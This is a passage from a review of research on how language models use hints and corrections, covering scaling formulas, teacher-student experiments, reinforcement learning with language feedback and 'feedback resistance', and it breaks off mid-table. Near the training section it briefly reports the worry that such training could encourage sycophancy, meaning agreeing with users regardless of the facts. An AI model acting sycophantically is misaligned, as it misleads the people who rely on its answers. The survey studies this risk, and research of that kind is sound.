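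The formula implies that this exchange rate is the same at every level of accuracy above the floor. To check this, van Adrichem and colleagues plotted the combinations of size and hint level that produced equal accuracy. These formed roughly parallel diagonal lines, as the formula requires, although the fit was better for some families than for others. Delphi's largest departures from this pattern were near the floor, where masked hints made less difference between the smaller models.

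The formula has six fitted values for each model family and kind of hint. Its average error was 3.1 percentage points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Fitting a separate curve to every model and every hint level required between 42 and 102 fitted values and reduced these errors only to 1.8 and 1.6 points.

### Predicting larger models

A better test is whether the formula predicts results that were not used to fit it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to the scores of the smallest models in a family at all hint levels, then set H to 0 to predict how the larger models would do without hints. They averaged the predictions from masking and truncation. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the same small models' scores without hints.

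Across all the families and tests, the median error in predicting the largest model's score was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. Predictions with hints were better in 17 of the 19 comparisons in the main set. The ordinary curve without hints sometimes failed completely. For example, it predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve almost every AIME problem, but the true score was 12%. The prediction with hints was off by 3 points.

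For Delphi, the best predictions came from a third kind of help, called logit mixing. At each step, a program multiplies a teacher model's scores for the possible next tokens by H and adds them to the student model's own scores. The same formula fitted these results with an average error of 1.7 points, even though logit mixing does not give corrections in words. Fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ training operations, the formula predicted the accuracy of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. That model's actual accuracy was 25.9%, which the ordinary curve underestimated by 13 points.

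The accuracy of these predictions depended partly on averaging out random variation between training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues had three versions of each Delphi model below the largest size, trained with different random seeds. With only one version of each, the average error of the predictions from logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. For predictions more than a factor of ten beyond the fitted Delphi models, masking and truncation had large errors in opposite directions, so averaging their predictions cancelled much of the error.

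Delphi is also the only one of the five families designed for this kind of study, with the same training recipe at every size. In the other families, training may differ between sizes in ways that look like effects of size.

### Why raw and normalised gain disagree

The formula also explains why studies can reach opposite conclusions about which models benefit most. The next table uses the same invented exchange rate, with β₃ = −21, and assumes accuracy can range from 0 to 100% (F = L = 0 and A = 1). Every model receives half of the solution.

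| Parameters | Without hint | With hint | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.3 points | 2% |
| 1 billion | 4.7% | 18.2% | 13.5 points | 14% |
| 10 billion | 26.9% | 62.2% | 35.4 points | 48% |
| 100 billion | 73.1% | 92.4% | 19.3 points | 72% |
| 1,000 billion | 95.3% | 98.9% | 3.6 points | 77% |

Medium-sized models gain the most percentage points from hints. The smallest models are too far from solving the problems for half a solution to help much, while the largest have few errors left to fix. The gain therefore rises with size across the three smallest models and falls across the three largest, so studies that tested only one of these groups would reach opposite conclusions. A harder test moves the peak towards larger models, so which models gain the most points depends as much on the difficulty of the test as on the models.

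Normalised gain rises with model size across the whole range. In this simple version of the formula, it equals the accuracy with the hint multiplied by 1 − e^(−β₂H), a factor that is the same for every model. The pattern can fail at high accuracy if even the best hints leave some problems unsolved, which may be why the 3B Llama model did slightly better than the 8B one with the longest hints.

Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, found gains that fit the lower part of this curve. They had four mathematics models solve problems step by step, with one short hint for each step. The gains were generally larger on harder tests and for more capable models. The largest gain, on 29 AIME problems, was 48 percentage points, or 14 more problems solved. But all four models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, so their differences in ability probably reflect training more than size.

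The models can also be compared by their odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Under the formula, with no floor and a ceiling of 100%, a given hint multiplies these odds by the same factor, e^(β₂H), whatever the model's size. The Llama results are close to this. A 50% hint multiplied the odds by 1.8 for the 1B model, 1.7 for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 8B model, and a 90% hint multiplied them by 4.2, 4.6 and 3.6. By this measure the three models benefited about equally, and most of the disagreement between raw and normalised gain comes from their different starting points. This is one test with three models, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that hints favour one size.

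Normalised gain can also help to detect hints that leak the answer. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a "hint" that supplies the right answer with probability H. This raises a model's accuracy from a to H + (1 − H)a. The raw gain is H(1 − a), so the normalised gain is H for every model. A normalised gain that varies with model size therefore suggests that models had to do more with the hint than copy an answer.

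### Each model's own failures or the same problems

Normalised gain measures each model's improvement on the problems it failed, which should favour small models because their failures include many easier problems. Li and Goyal (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*.

They selected mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then inserted between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. They reported results for each model's own failures and for problems that all ten models in the comparison had failed. Two of the families included models of different sizes:

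| Model | Own failures solved | Shared failures solved |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 1.5B | 28.4% | 3.0% |
| R1-Qwen, 7B | 19.7% | 6.0% |
| R1-Qwen, 32B | 22.5% | 9.2% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 32.7% | 5.7% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 20.6% | 9.1% |

The smallest models seemed to make the best use of hints when each model was tested on its own failures, but the larger models in both families did better when tested on the same problems as the smaller ones. The shared problems give a fairer comparison, but they are unusually hard, since even the 32B model could rarely solve them without hints. Some of the successes may also come from retrying, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will sometimes solve it again without a hint.

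The Llama results are more convincing because the 1B model had a lower normalised gain than the 3B model at every hint length, even though this measure should have favoured the 1B model.

### Corrections after a wrong answer

All of these studies give the model part of a solution before it answers, so they do not test whether larger or smaller models are better at abandoning their own mistakes.

The planted errors in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues are closer to real corrections, and the comparison with unaided revisions excludes most of the effect of retrying. Their text gives a rise from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, and from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen gained 35 points and Gemini only 9. But feedback repaired about 68% of the errors that Gemini had left without it, compared with about 61% for Qwen. (The paper's tables give Qwen's scores as 49.2% and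 80.8%, which would make its share 62%.)

That difference is too small to show that the larger model used feedback better. Based on the figures in the tables, Gemini repaired 79% of its remaining errors when cause and effect had been swapped, while Qwen repaired 55%. Gemini also repaired a slightly larger share of omissions, but Qwen repaired a slightly larger share of swapped names and reversed conditions. Gemini had only about 60 to 75 errors left of each kind, so a few more or fewer repairs would change its percentages noticeably.

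The gap between Gemini and Qwen was wider when the feedback revealed less. When users only pointed out the problem, Gemini repaired about half of its remaining errors and Qwen about a third. This resembles the Llama results, in which the stronger model needed a shorter hint. In the real conversations, feedback resolved 63% of Gemini's remaining issues and 36% of Qwen's, although the scoring there was much less reliable. Gemini and Qwen come from different companies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

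Ye and Yin, who used only Qwen models, show the conflict more clearly in their work on correcting logical formulas. The table compares informative feedback with the message "Incorrect, try again".

| Model | Extra accuracy from informative feedback | Share of remaining errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5 points | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0 points | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 points | 83% |
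| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.6 points | 95% |

Although the weaker models gained more points, the stronger ones corrected a much larger share of their errors. The smallest model Ye and Yin tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained only one point over its first attempt, so the gain in points rose and then fell with model size, as the formula predicts. The two strongest models were also from a newer generation, so some of their advantage may come from better training.

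## Model families, training and the ability to use corrections

Models of about the same size can start with the same score but end with very different scores after the same corrections. Part of this difference arises because some models gain more than others just by trying again. The rest seems to depend at least as much on how the models were trained as on their number of parameters. Further training can make a model noticeably better at using corrections.

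### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał and colleagues compared thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came from four families:

| Family | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | Google | 2, 4, 26 and 31 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 1, 3 and 8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 2, 4, 9 and 27 |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 and 120 |

Each model served as a student for every teacher, including itself, which made 169 pairs. All the pairs worked on four tasks: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages (Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). For programming and grid puzzles, the teacher also saw a report from the checking program, such as which test had failed. Part of the benefit of feedback on those two tasks may therefore come from the report rather than the teacher's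 analysis.

The students had up to ten attempts per problem under three conditions: no feedback, feedback they wrote themselves, or feedback from whichever teacher helped them most.

| Task | Retry only | Self-written feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

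On Omni-MATH, the students solved about 23% of the problems on their first attempt. Retrying alone added 21 percentage points and the best teacher's feedback added 37, so more than half of the improvement with the best teacher could have come from retrying. On the other tasks, that share was between 43% and 51%.

The best teacher's advantage is slightly inflated because Cupiał and colleagues chose that teacher after seeing the results. With about 500 problems, a score can easily be off by two points by chance, and the highest of thirteen scores is more likely to be too high. But errors of this size could not produce an advantage of 10 to 17 points over retrying.

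The benefit of self-written feedback is much less certain. It looks largest on ARC-AGI-1, at 8.7 points, but about half of that comes from one model, Gemma4-31B. It solved 53% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the run with self-written feedback and only about 11% in the retry run. Both scores were measured before the model received any feedback, so they should have been nearly equal, and something probably went wrong in the retry run.

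Averaged over all pairs, the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87% of the total gain, depending on the task, and the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58%.

### How much depends on the student

Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher mattered more to a pair's gain. They predicted each pair's gain from the student's average gain alone, and then from the teacher's alone. The student's average explained 77% to 97% of the variation between pairs, depending on the task, and the teacher's explained 1% to 12%.

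They conclude that the student's ability to use feedback is the main bottleneck. However, the gains in this calculation include the effect of retrying, which also differs between students. Four students with nearly equal starting scores on Omni-MATH and the same best teacher, Gemma4-26B, show how much this matters.

| Student | First attempt | Ten attempts, retry only | Ten attempts, Gemma4-26B as teacher |
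|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 11.3% | 22.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama 8B | 11.0% | 24.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.1% | 40.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.6% | 34.4% | 68.0% |

With the same teacher, the 4B Qwen model finished almost 14 points ahead of the 8B Llama model, but it was already 15 points ahead when both models only retried. Feedback then added 25 points for the 4B Qwen model and 27 for Llama, so the final lead doesn't show that Qwen used feedback better. The 9B Qwen model did gain more from feedback, at 34 points.

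First-attempt scores may also understate what some of the models can do. Gemma4-26B solved about 24% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, while the much smaller Gemma4-4B solved about 45%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at math. A limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have cut off the larger model's solutions, or the larger model may have had trouble with the answer format. Cupiał and colleagues note that a very large improvement on the second attempt can indicate such problems.

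The share of the variation explained by the student also depends on which models are tested. The smallest Llama model solved less than 1% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles regardless of the teacher, while the best students solved about three quarters. When students differ this much, the teacher can explain only a small part of the variation. The teacher's share would probably be larger among students of similar ability.

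A given student's results still depended on the choice of teacher. The gap between results with the best and worst teachers averaged 16 points on Omni-MATH and Codeforces, 12 on Linguini and 9 on ARC-AGI-1. The best solver was often not the best teacher. In about 30% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers, the one with the lower first-attempt score led to better results. Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students on Omni-MATH, although GPT-OSS-120B solved more than twice as many problems on its first attempt. The doubts about Gemma4-26B's score weaken this example.

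The information given to the teacher can matter more than the choice of teacher model. In a separate test with the Gemma models, giving the teacher the right answer raised the final score on Linguini from 19.5% to 46.3%. The effect was much smaller on the other tasks, and on Codeforces, where the teacher already had the test results, adding a reference solution made almost no difference.

### Gemma4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B

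Cupiał and colleagues use two models to show that scoring high at first and responding well to feedback are different abilities. The rows for the average teacher cover all thirteen teachers.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| **Codeforces** | | |
| First attempt | 68.3% | 57.5% |
| Ten attempts, retry only | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| Ten attempts, average teacher | 81.2% | 91.1% |
| **Linguini** | | |
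| First attempt | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Ten attempts, retry only | 27.7% | 32.1% |
| Ten attempts, average teacher | 25.4% | 36.8% |

On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started 11 points ahead of Gemma4-31B and finished 10 behind. Most of this reversal came from retrying, since Gemma also overtook GPT-OSS when both models only retried. Feedback from the average teacher added about 7 more points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-OSS, or 44% and 16% of the problems each had left unsolved after retrying. On Linguini, the average teacher's feedback added about 5 points for Gemma, but GPT-OSS scored slightly lower with it than with retrying alone. Gemma therefore seems to use feedback better, but by much less than the difference in raw gain suggests.

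The result was different on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-OSS-120B gained slightly more than Gemma4-31B, although Gemma started much higher and stayed ahead.

GPT-OSS-120B has four times as many parameters in total as the other model, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. By that count, it is the smaller of the two. The models also come from different companies and were trained with different data and methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

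### Hints that models write for themselves

When a model writes its own hints, it has to be both a good teacher and a good student. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters could do this if they knew the right answer:

1. The model answers a question about arithmetic, logic or sport.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model receives its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the right answer. It then writes a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped.
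3. A program rejects any hint that contains the right answer. After three failed tries, it masks the answer instead.
4. The model answers the original question again with the hint added.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. In a smaller set of comparisons, telling the model only that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by 2.45 points. This baseline was inflated because some sports questions had only two possible answers, so telling the model it was wrong revealed the right one.

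Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read the hints and found that many were too general, self-contradictory or meaningless. The two models specialised in mathematics often invented a continuation of the problem or repeated the same tokens. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. This could be because harder problems lead to longer hints, so they examined 100 cases of similar difficulty by hand. In these cases too, the long hints were mostly noisy and unsuccessful, while short, specific ones led to right answers.

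They also compared the most common keywords in successful and unsuccessful hints and found little difference. But terms such as "hockey player" and "total cost" show only what a question was about, so the comparison reveals little about hint quality.

The hints probably failed because the models could not write good ones, since small models can use good hints from other models. On Omni-MATH, Llama 8B reached 20.7% with its own feedback, which was worse than retrying, and 51.8% with feedback from Gemma4-26B. Gemma4-26B itself rose from 49.8% with retries to 67.2% with its own feedback, almost as high as with its best teacher, even though it did not see the right answers. Size alone does not explain which models benefit from their own feedback, because GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5% when it used its own.

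In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a small model wrote a hint for each step of a mathematics problem, and a separate model with 7 billion parameters followed the hints to the right answer. The first hint was poor, but the later ones made up for it. This is a single case, but it suggests that dividing a problem into steps may make hints easier to write.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

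Developers train reasoning models to check and revise their work in their chain of thought. The evidence is mixed on whether this training helps the models use corrections.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found that reasoning models had a clear advantage in programming. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same pretrained model, and both have 671 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that the two OpenAI models are also the same size as each other. Each model had ten attempts at each of 32 hard problems, and after each failure it received error messages or the details of a failed test.

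The reasoning models kept improving over the attempts, while the two non-reasoning models often stopped improving after one or two. When a Python program gave a wrong output, R1's next version passed more tests in 60% of cases, compared with 29% for V3. For the OpenAI models, the figures were 52% for the reasoning model and 24% for the non-reasoning model. When a program was correct but too slow, R1 and V3 each improved it only about 15% of the time.

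These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. A model stops working on a problem once it has solved it, so if it solves few problems, most of its failures come from problems it can't solve. In Python, V3 produced 210 wrong outputs and R1 only 75. The experiment also had no retry baseline, so it can't show whether the reasoning models used the error messages better or were just more likely to succeed on each new attempt.

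In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for one pair of models on a much broader test. They collected 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each answer, they told the model which requirements it had missed. A problem counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement. After four rounds of feedback, the share of problems solved rose from 20.9% to 89.5% for the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and from 16.0% to 77.5% for the reasoning version.

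Limiting the reasoning models' answers to 10,000 tokens may have put these models at a disadvantage. The feedback was also much more explicit than an error message because it named the missing requirement, which probably made a long chain of thought less useful.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found that reasoning and ordinary models gained equally from their own hints. However, the models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and sometimes only 256, so the reasoning models had little room to reason.

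Where a hint appears may matter more for reasoning models. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes attempts to insert hints into the middle of a model's chain of thought. In early runs, the model often stopped reasoning immediately, or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" and returned to its original approach. The researchers therefore rewrote the hints in the model's own style and, for 200 tokens after the hint, prevented the model from ending its reasoning or using such words.

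### Training a model to use corrections

Klissarov and colleagues first tested how well leading models of 2025 used corrections without special training. They gave GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) several rounds of feedback on four kinds of hard problem. The larger Gemini models generally did better than the smaller ones. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems where the two had started almost level. All four models still failed to solve many problems.

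They then trained models to do better, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback:

1. The student works on a problem over several turns with a teacher that has privileged information, as in the attempt-and-correct experiment. The teacher can be a copy of the student.
2. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the maximum number of turns, and zero otherwise.
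3. The training procedure adjusts the student's parameters to make the replies in successful conversations more probable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems rewards only the first answer. With this method, a student whose first answer is wrong can still earn the reward, but often only by using the hint. The method needs only problems with known answers, not human-written corrections or a stronger model.

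After this training on a private set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 when both received feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved Flash only slightly.

An example from HardMath2 suggests that training made Flash more likely to change its answer after a hint. The problem is to find how the solution of an equation behaves far from the origin. Both the original and the trained version first assumed that the solution shrinks to zero, and the teacher told both that this was the mistake. The original version reasoned about the objection but repeated its answer exactly. After another hint, it gave the same answer a third time without any reasoning. The trained version tried solutions that approach a constant, got the constant wrong, and found the right answer after a second hint. Klissarov and colleagues call this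 tendency to change an answer "in-context plasticity".

### Whether the skill transfers

If the training taught only mathematics, it should not help with other subjects. Klissarov and colleagues tested the trained version of Flash on three other tasks with feedback from a teacher.

| Task | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
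| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain was 7 points, but two thirds of it came from Linguini. On ten other tasks with several turns but no teacher, such as poker, mazes and word games, the average score rose from 46.9% to 51.7%. The largest gain was 19 points, on a word-grouping puzzle. Scores fell on two of the ten tasks, including a code-editing task.

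*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar method in more detail. Social meta-learning is a term from child psychology for learning how to learn from other people. Several Google DeepMind researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not independent evidence.

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. For each problem, the student held eight separate conversations with the teacher. The training procedure compared the reward r of each conversation with the rewards of the whole group:

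A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive A makes the student's replies in that conversation more probable, and a negative A makes them less probable. If two of eight conversations receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, A is about 1.7 for the successes and −0.6 for the failures. The procedure also multiplied the reward for later successes by 0.7 per turn, so training favored using feedback quickly.

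The training conversations had at most four turns, but the trained model kept improving for up to ten when tested. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well on the first attempt but then fell further and further behind. Training the model to imitate its own successful conversations was less effective than reinforcement learning. Training on either mathematics or programming also helped the model use feedback on the other.

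A stronger teacher gave more useful feedback during testing but made little difference during training. A model can apparently learn to use corrections from a teacher no better than itself, as long as the teacher has seen the answer.

The training also helped when users revealed a problem piece by piece, as in the experiment by Laban and Hayashi. Gemma's score on mathematics problems presented this way rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In another version, Cook and colleagues first trained the model on conversations in which questions replaced some of its wrong answers, and it became more than five times as likely to ask for missing information.

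Neither study reports how well the trained models do when they retry without feedback, so some of the improvement could come from more varied attempts. Retrying cannot explain one result from Cook and colleagues, who measured how probable the right answer was after each message from the teacher. For a model trained on successful conversations, the right answer became more probable as the conversation went on, while for the original model there was no clear trend.

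Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student to predict the teacher's messages without seeing the reference solution. The student could then criticise and correct its own work, which worked better than feedback from a teacher that knew the answer. This contrasts with the small models that could not write themselves useful hints even when they had the answer. Training may improve a model's ability to write good corrections as much as its ability to use them.

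Feedback can also improve training without making a model better at using feedback. In the formula above, A provides no information when all the attempts at a problem fail, because every reward is equal. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback only in these cases. The model tries again with the feedback, and its parameters change only if the checking program confirms that some of the new attempts succeeded. Across eight tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% after this training and 39.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These tests scored answers written without feedback, so they measured problem solving rather than the ability to use corrections.

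Training models to use corrections may make them accept corrections too readily. In these experiments, the teacher had good information and was meant to help, so the training did little to teach the student when to doubt a correction. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones too.

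### Size or training

If size were the main factor, feedback should fix a larger share of failures in the larger models of each family. Using Omni-MATH results from Cupiał and colleagues, the table shows the net share of problems that the best teacher's feedback solved, out of those that remained unsolved after retrying. Each row lists the models from smallest to largest.

| Family | Share solved with feedback |
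|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 19%, 31%, 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25%, 42%, 51%, 28% |
| Gemma4 | 34%, 23%, 36%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS | 14%, 6% |

The share rises with size for Llama and for the first three Qwen models, but not for Gemma or GPT-OSS. The low figures for the strongest models may partly reflect a ceiling. No model solved more than 73% of the problems under any condition, and several came close to that just by retrying, which left little room for feedback to help.

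A second comparison, by Lee and colleagues, has less of this problem because no model gained more than 2.6 points when it revised its answers without feedback.

| Model | First answer | After four rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (ordinary version) | 20.9% | 89.5% |

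Llama's final score more than doubled between 8B and 70B parameters but did not rise further at 405B. The 72B Qwen model finished 18 points above the 70B Llama model, and the newer 30B Qwen model beat the 405B Llama model. This resembles the earlier results on stereotyping, where Phi-3 did better than larger Llama models. Size seems to matter most for small models, which may be unable to carry out a correction at all, while family and generation matter more among larger models.

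Some training makes models worse at this kind of task. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on problems that took several turns, with feedback written by GPT-4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 8.5 points without the written feedback and 8.7 points with it. The two losses are nearly equal, so this training harmed the model's performance over several turns in general, not its use of feedback in particular. Instruction tuning lowered the score of the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama by 11.1 points without feedback and 15.4 with it, so that model also gained less from feedback.

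There were exceptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the models improved because their training data included multi-turn conversations. This fits the 2026 results, in which training on conversations helped but training on single answers hardly did.

The training experiments are better evidence than any comparison of families, because they change one model's training and keep its size the same. They show that training can close most of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on one hard test. But Klissarov and colleagues compared the trained Flash with a Pro model that had not received the same training. Pro might also improve with it, which would widen the gap again.

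## Why models fail to use correct corrections

A model can receive an accurate, detailed correction and still get the answer wrong, sometimes ten times in a row. The model may be copying its earlier mistake, the correction may conflict with a fact the model learned in training, or the model may be unable to make the correction. The evidence is strongest for copying, especially in small models, but preventing it does not always lead to a right answer.

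### Ten rounds of good feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues tested how far models improve when the feedback is nearly ideal. They ran the attempt-and-correct experiment with five student models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The models worked on nine tasks:

- AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (mathematics)
- TriviaQA and PopQA (factual questions)
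- MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions, the last on difficult science)
- Multiplication of five-digit numbers, in ordinary arithmetic and in base 16

After each wrong answer, the student model received one of three types of feedback. The simplest stated only that the answer was wrong. In the second, the student model saw the right answer and wrote its own analysis of the mistake. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the analysis. A program masked the right answer before the student model tried again.

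The three Llama models scored 27 to 33 percentage points higher on AIME, and 7 to 13 points higher on GPQA, when given GPT-4.1 mini's analysis as feedback than when told only that they were wrong. Maverick scored highest, with 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with a target accuracy, the score an ideal model would get if it used all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because some of the feedback was bad. To find out how much, they had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the unsuccessful exchanges and judge what went wrong in each. For example, if a student model still fails 20 of 100 problems after ten rounds, and o4-mini attributes five of those failures to bad feedback, the target would be about 95% and the model would be 15 points short.

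The models levelled off below their targets on all nine tasks. Even the best fell 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the AIME shortfall is five to eight problems.

The most extreme result came from multiplication in base 16. The questions look like ordinary multiplication but follow different rules. For example, 7 × 5 is written 23, meaning two sixteens and three. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got more than 20% of the base-16 problems right after ten rounds.

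### Whether the models were resisting

Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to what they call feedback resistance. The table shows the share of Claude's unsolved problems that o4-mini classified this way.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

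o4-mini attributed most of the other failures to the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its decisions in a sample, so the classification seems fairly reliable. But some of the percentages are probably based on very few problems. For example, 85.7% could be six problems out of seven.

"Resistance" may also be the wrong word. The category covers any case in which the model did not incorporate the feedback properly, so it could include failed attempts to follow the feedback as well as responses that made no use of it. A separate category covered problems that were too complicated for the model, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model could have followed the feedback.

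In at least one case, the student model may have been right. The paper's example of resistance is a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini, working from an answer key with a different answer, gave a hint that pointed to another cereal, and Scout answered wheat again. Norman Borlaug's wheat varieties are usually credited with starting the Green Revolution, so wheat is a reasonable answer. If other questions have doubtful answer keys, the target accuracy is too high.

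The reference solutions may contain errors too. One solution printed in the paper, for ordinary multiplication, adds four correct partial products but gets 242,579,910 instead of 242,720,910. The error may be confined to this example, since Claude could hardly have scored almost perfectly if many of the solutions were wrong.

The student models in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones. In the closest evidence, Ye and Yin's work on logical formulas, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with feedback, so it can have resisted feedback only rarely. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed many of the harder problems that Klissarov and colleagues gave them. The exact shortfalls in *Feedback Friction* are probably out of date, but the best models of late 2025 could still fail after good feedback.

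### Remedies and causes that Jiang and colleagues tested

Jiang and colleagues tested whether more randomness helps a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, by 0.15 each round. The two Llama 4 models gave more varied answers, but hardly any more of them were right.

A second remedy worked better. In each round, the model wrote 25 answers, and a program discarded those already marked wrong and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose noticeably but stayed below the target. On multiple-choice questions, this method is a process of elimination, so a model can keep failing only if the rounds run out or all 25 answers repeat options already marked wrong. Presenting the feedback as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference.

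They also looked for properties of the questions that might explain the failures:

- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 was not consistently better or worse at using feedback about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- **Complexity.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started near zero on both.
- **The questions themselves.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. They left 29 different GPQA questions unsolved between them, and only two of these defeated all three.

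Confidence is the one property that may matter, depending on how it is measured. An early version of the paper measured it as the average probability of the tokens in the first answer and found no clear link with improvement. According to Jiang and colleagues, the published version uses semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers to the same question have the same meaning. By that measure, confident answers were harder to correct.

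Confidence may make a model ignore feedback, but a less confident model also gives more varied answers, which makes it more likely to get a retry right by chance. Separating the two effects would require measuring how often models at each level of confidence succeed when they retry without feedback.

### Copying the failed attempt

In these experiments, every earlier answer stayed in the prompt, so by the last round the prompt contained many of the model's own wrong answers. That alone could make the model repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in agents that call tools. A tool call is a line, such as find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'), that a program runs. If the call fails, most agent programs add the call and the error message to the prompt, and the model tries again.

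Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. To give them all the same mistakes, he altered correct calls, for example by leaving out a required argument. He then compared how probable each model found the failed call before and after the failure was recorded:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

Here C is the prompt before the attempt, a is the failed call and e is the error message. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the call less probable, as intended. But G was negative for all six models, and the odds of each token in the failed call became about 2.8 times as high on average.

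The record contains two things that could have caused this, the text of the call and the news that it failed. Gumaan separated them by replacing the error message with a neutral message n, "Call recorded", which does not reveal whether the call worked:

text effect = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

message effect = log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The two add up to −G, the total increase. A model that understood the error message and acted on it would have a large negative message effect. The table gives three of the results, in natural logarithms.

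| Model and task | Text effect | Message effect | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tool calls | 9.91 | 4.00 | 13.91 |
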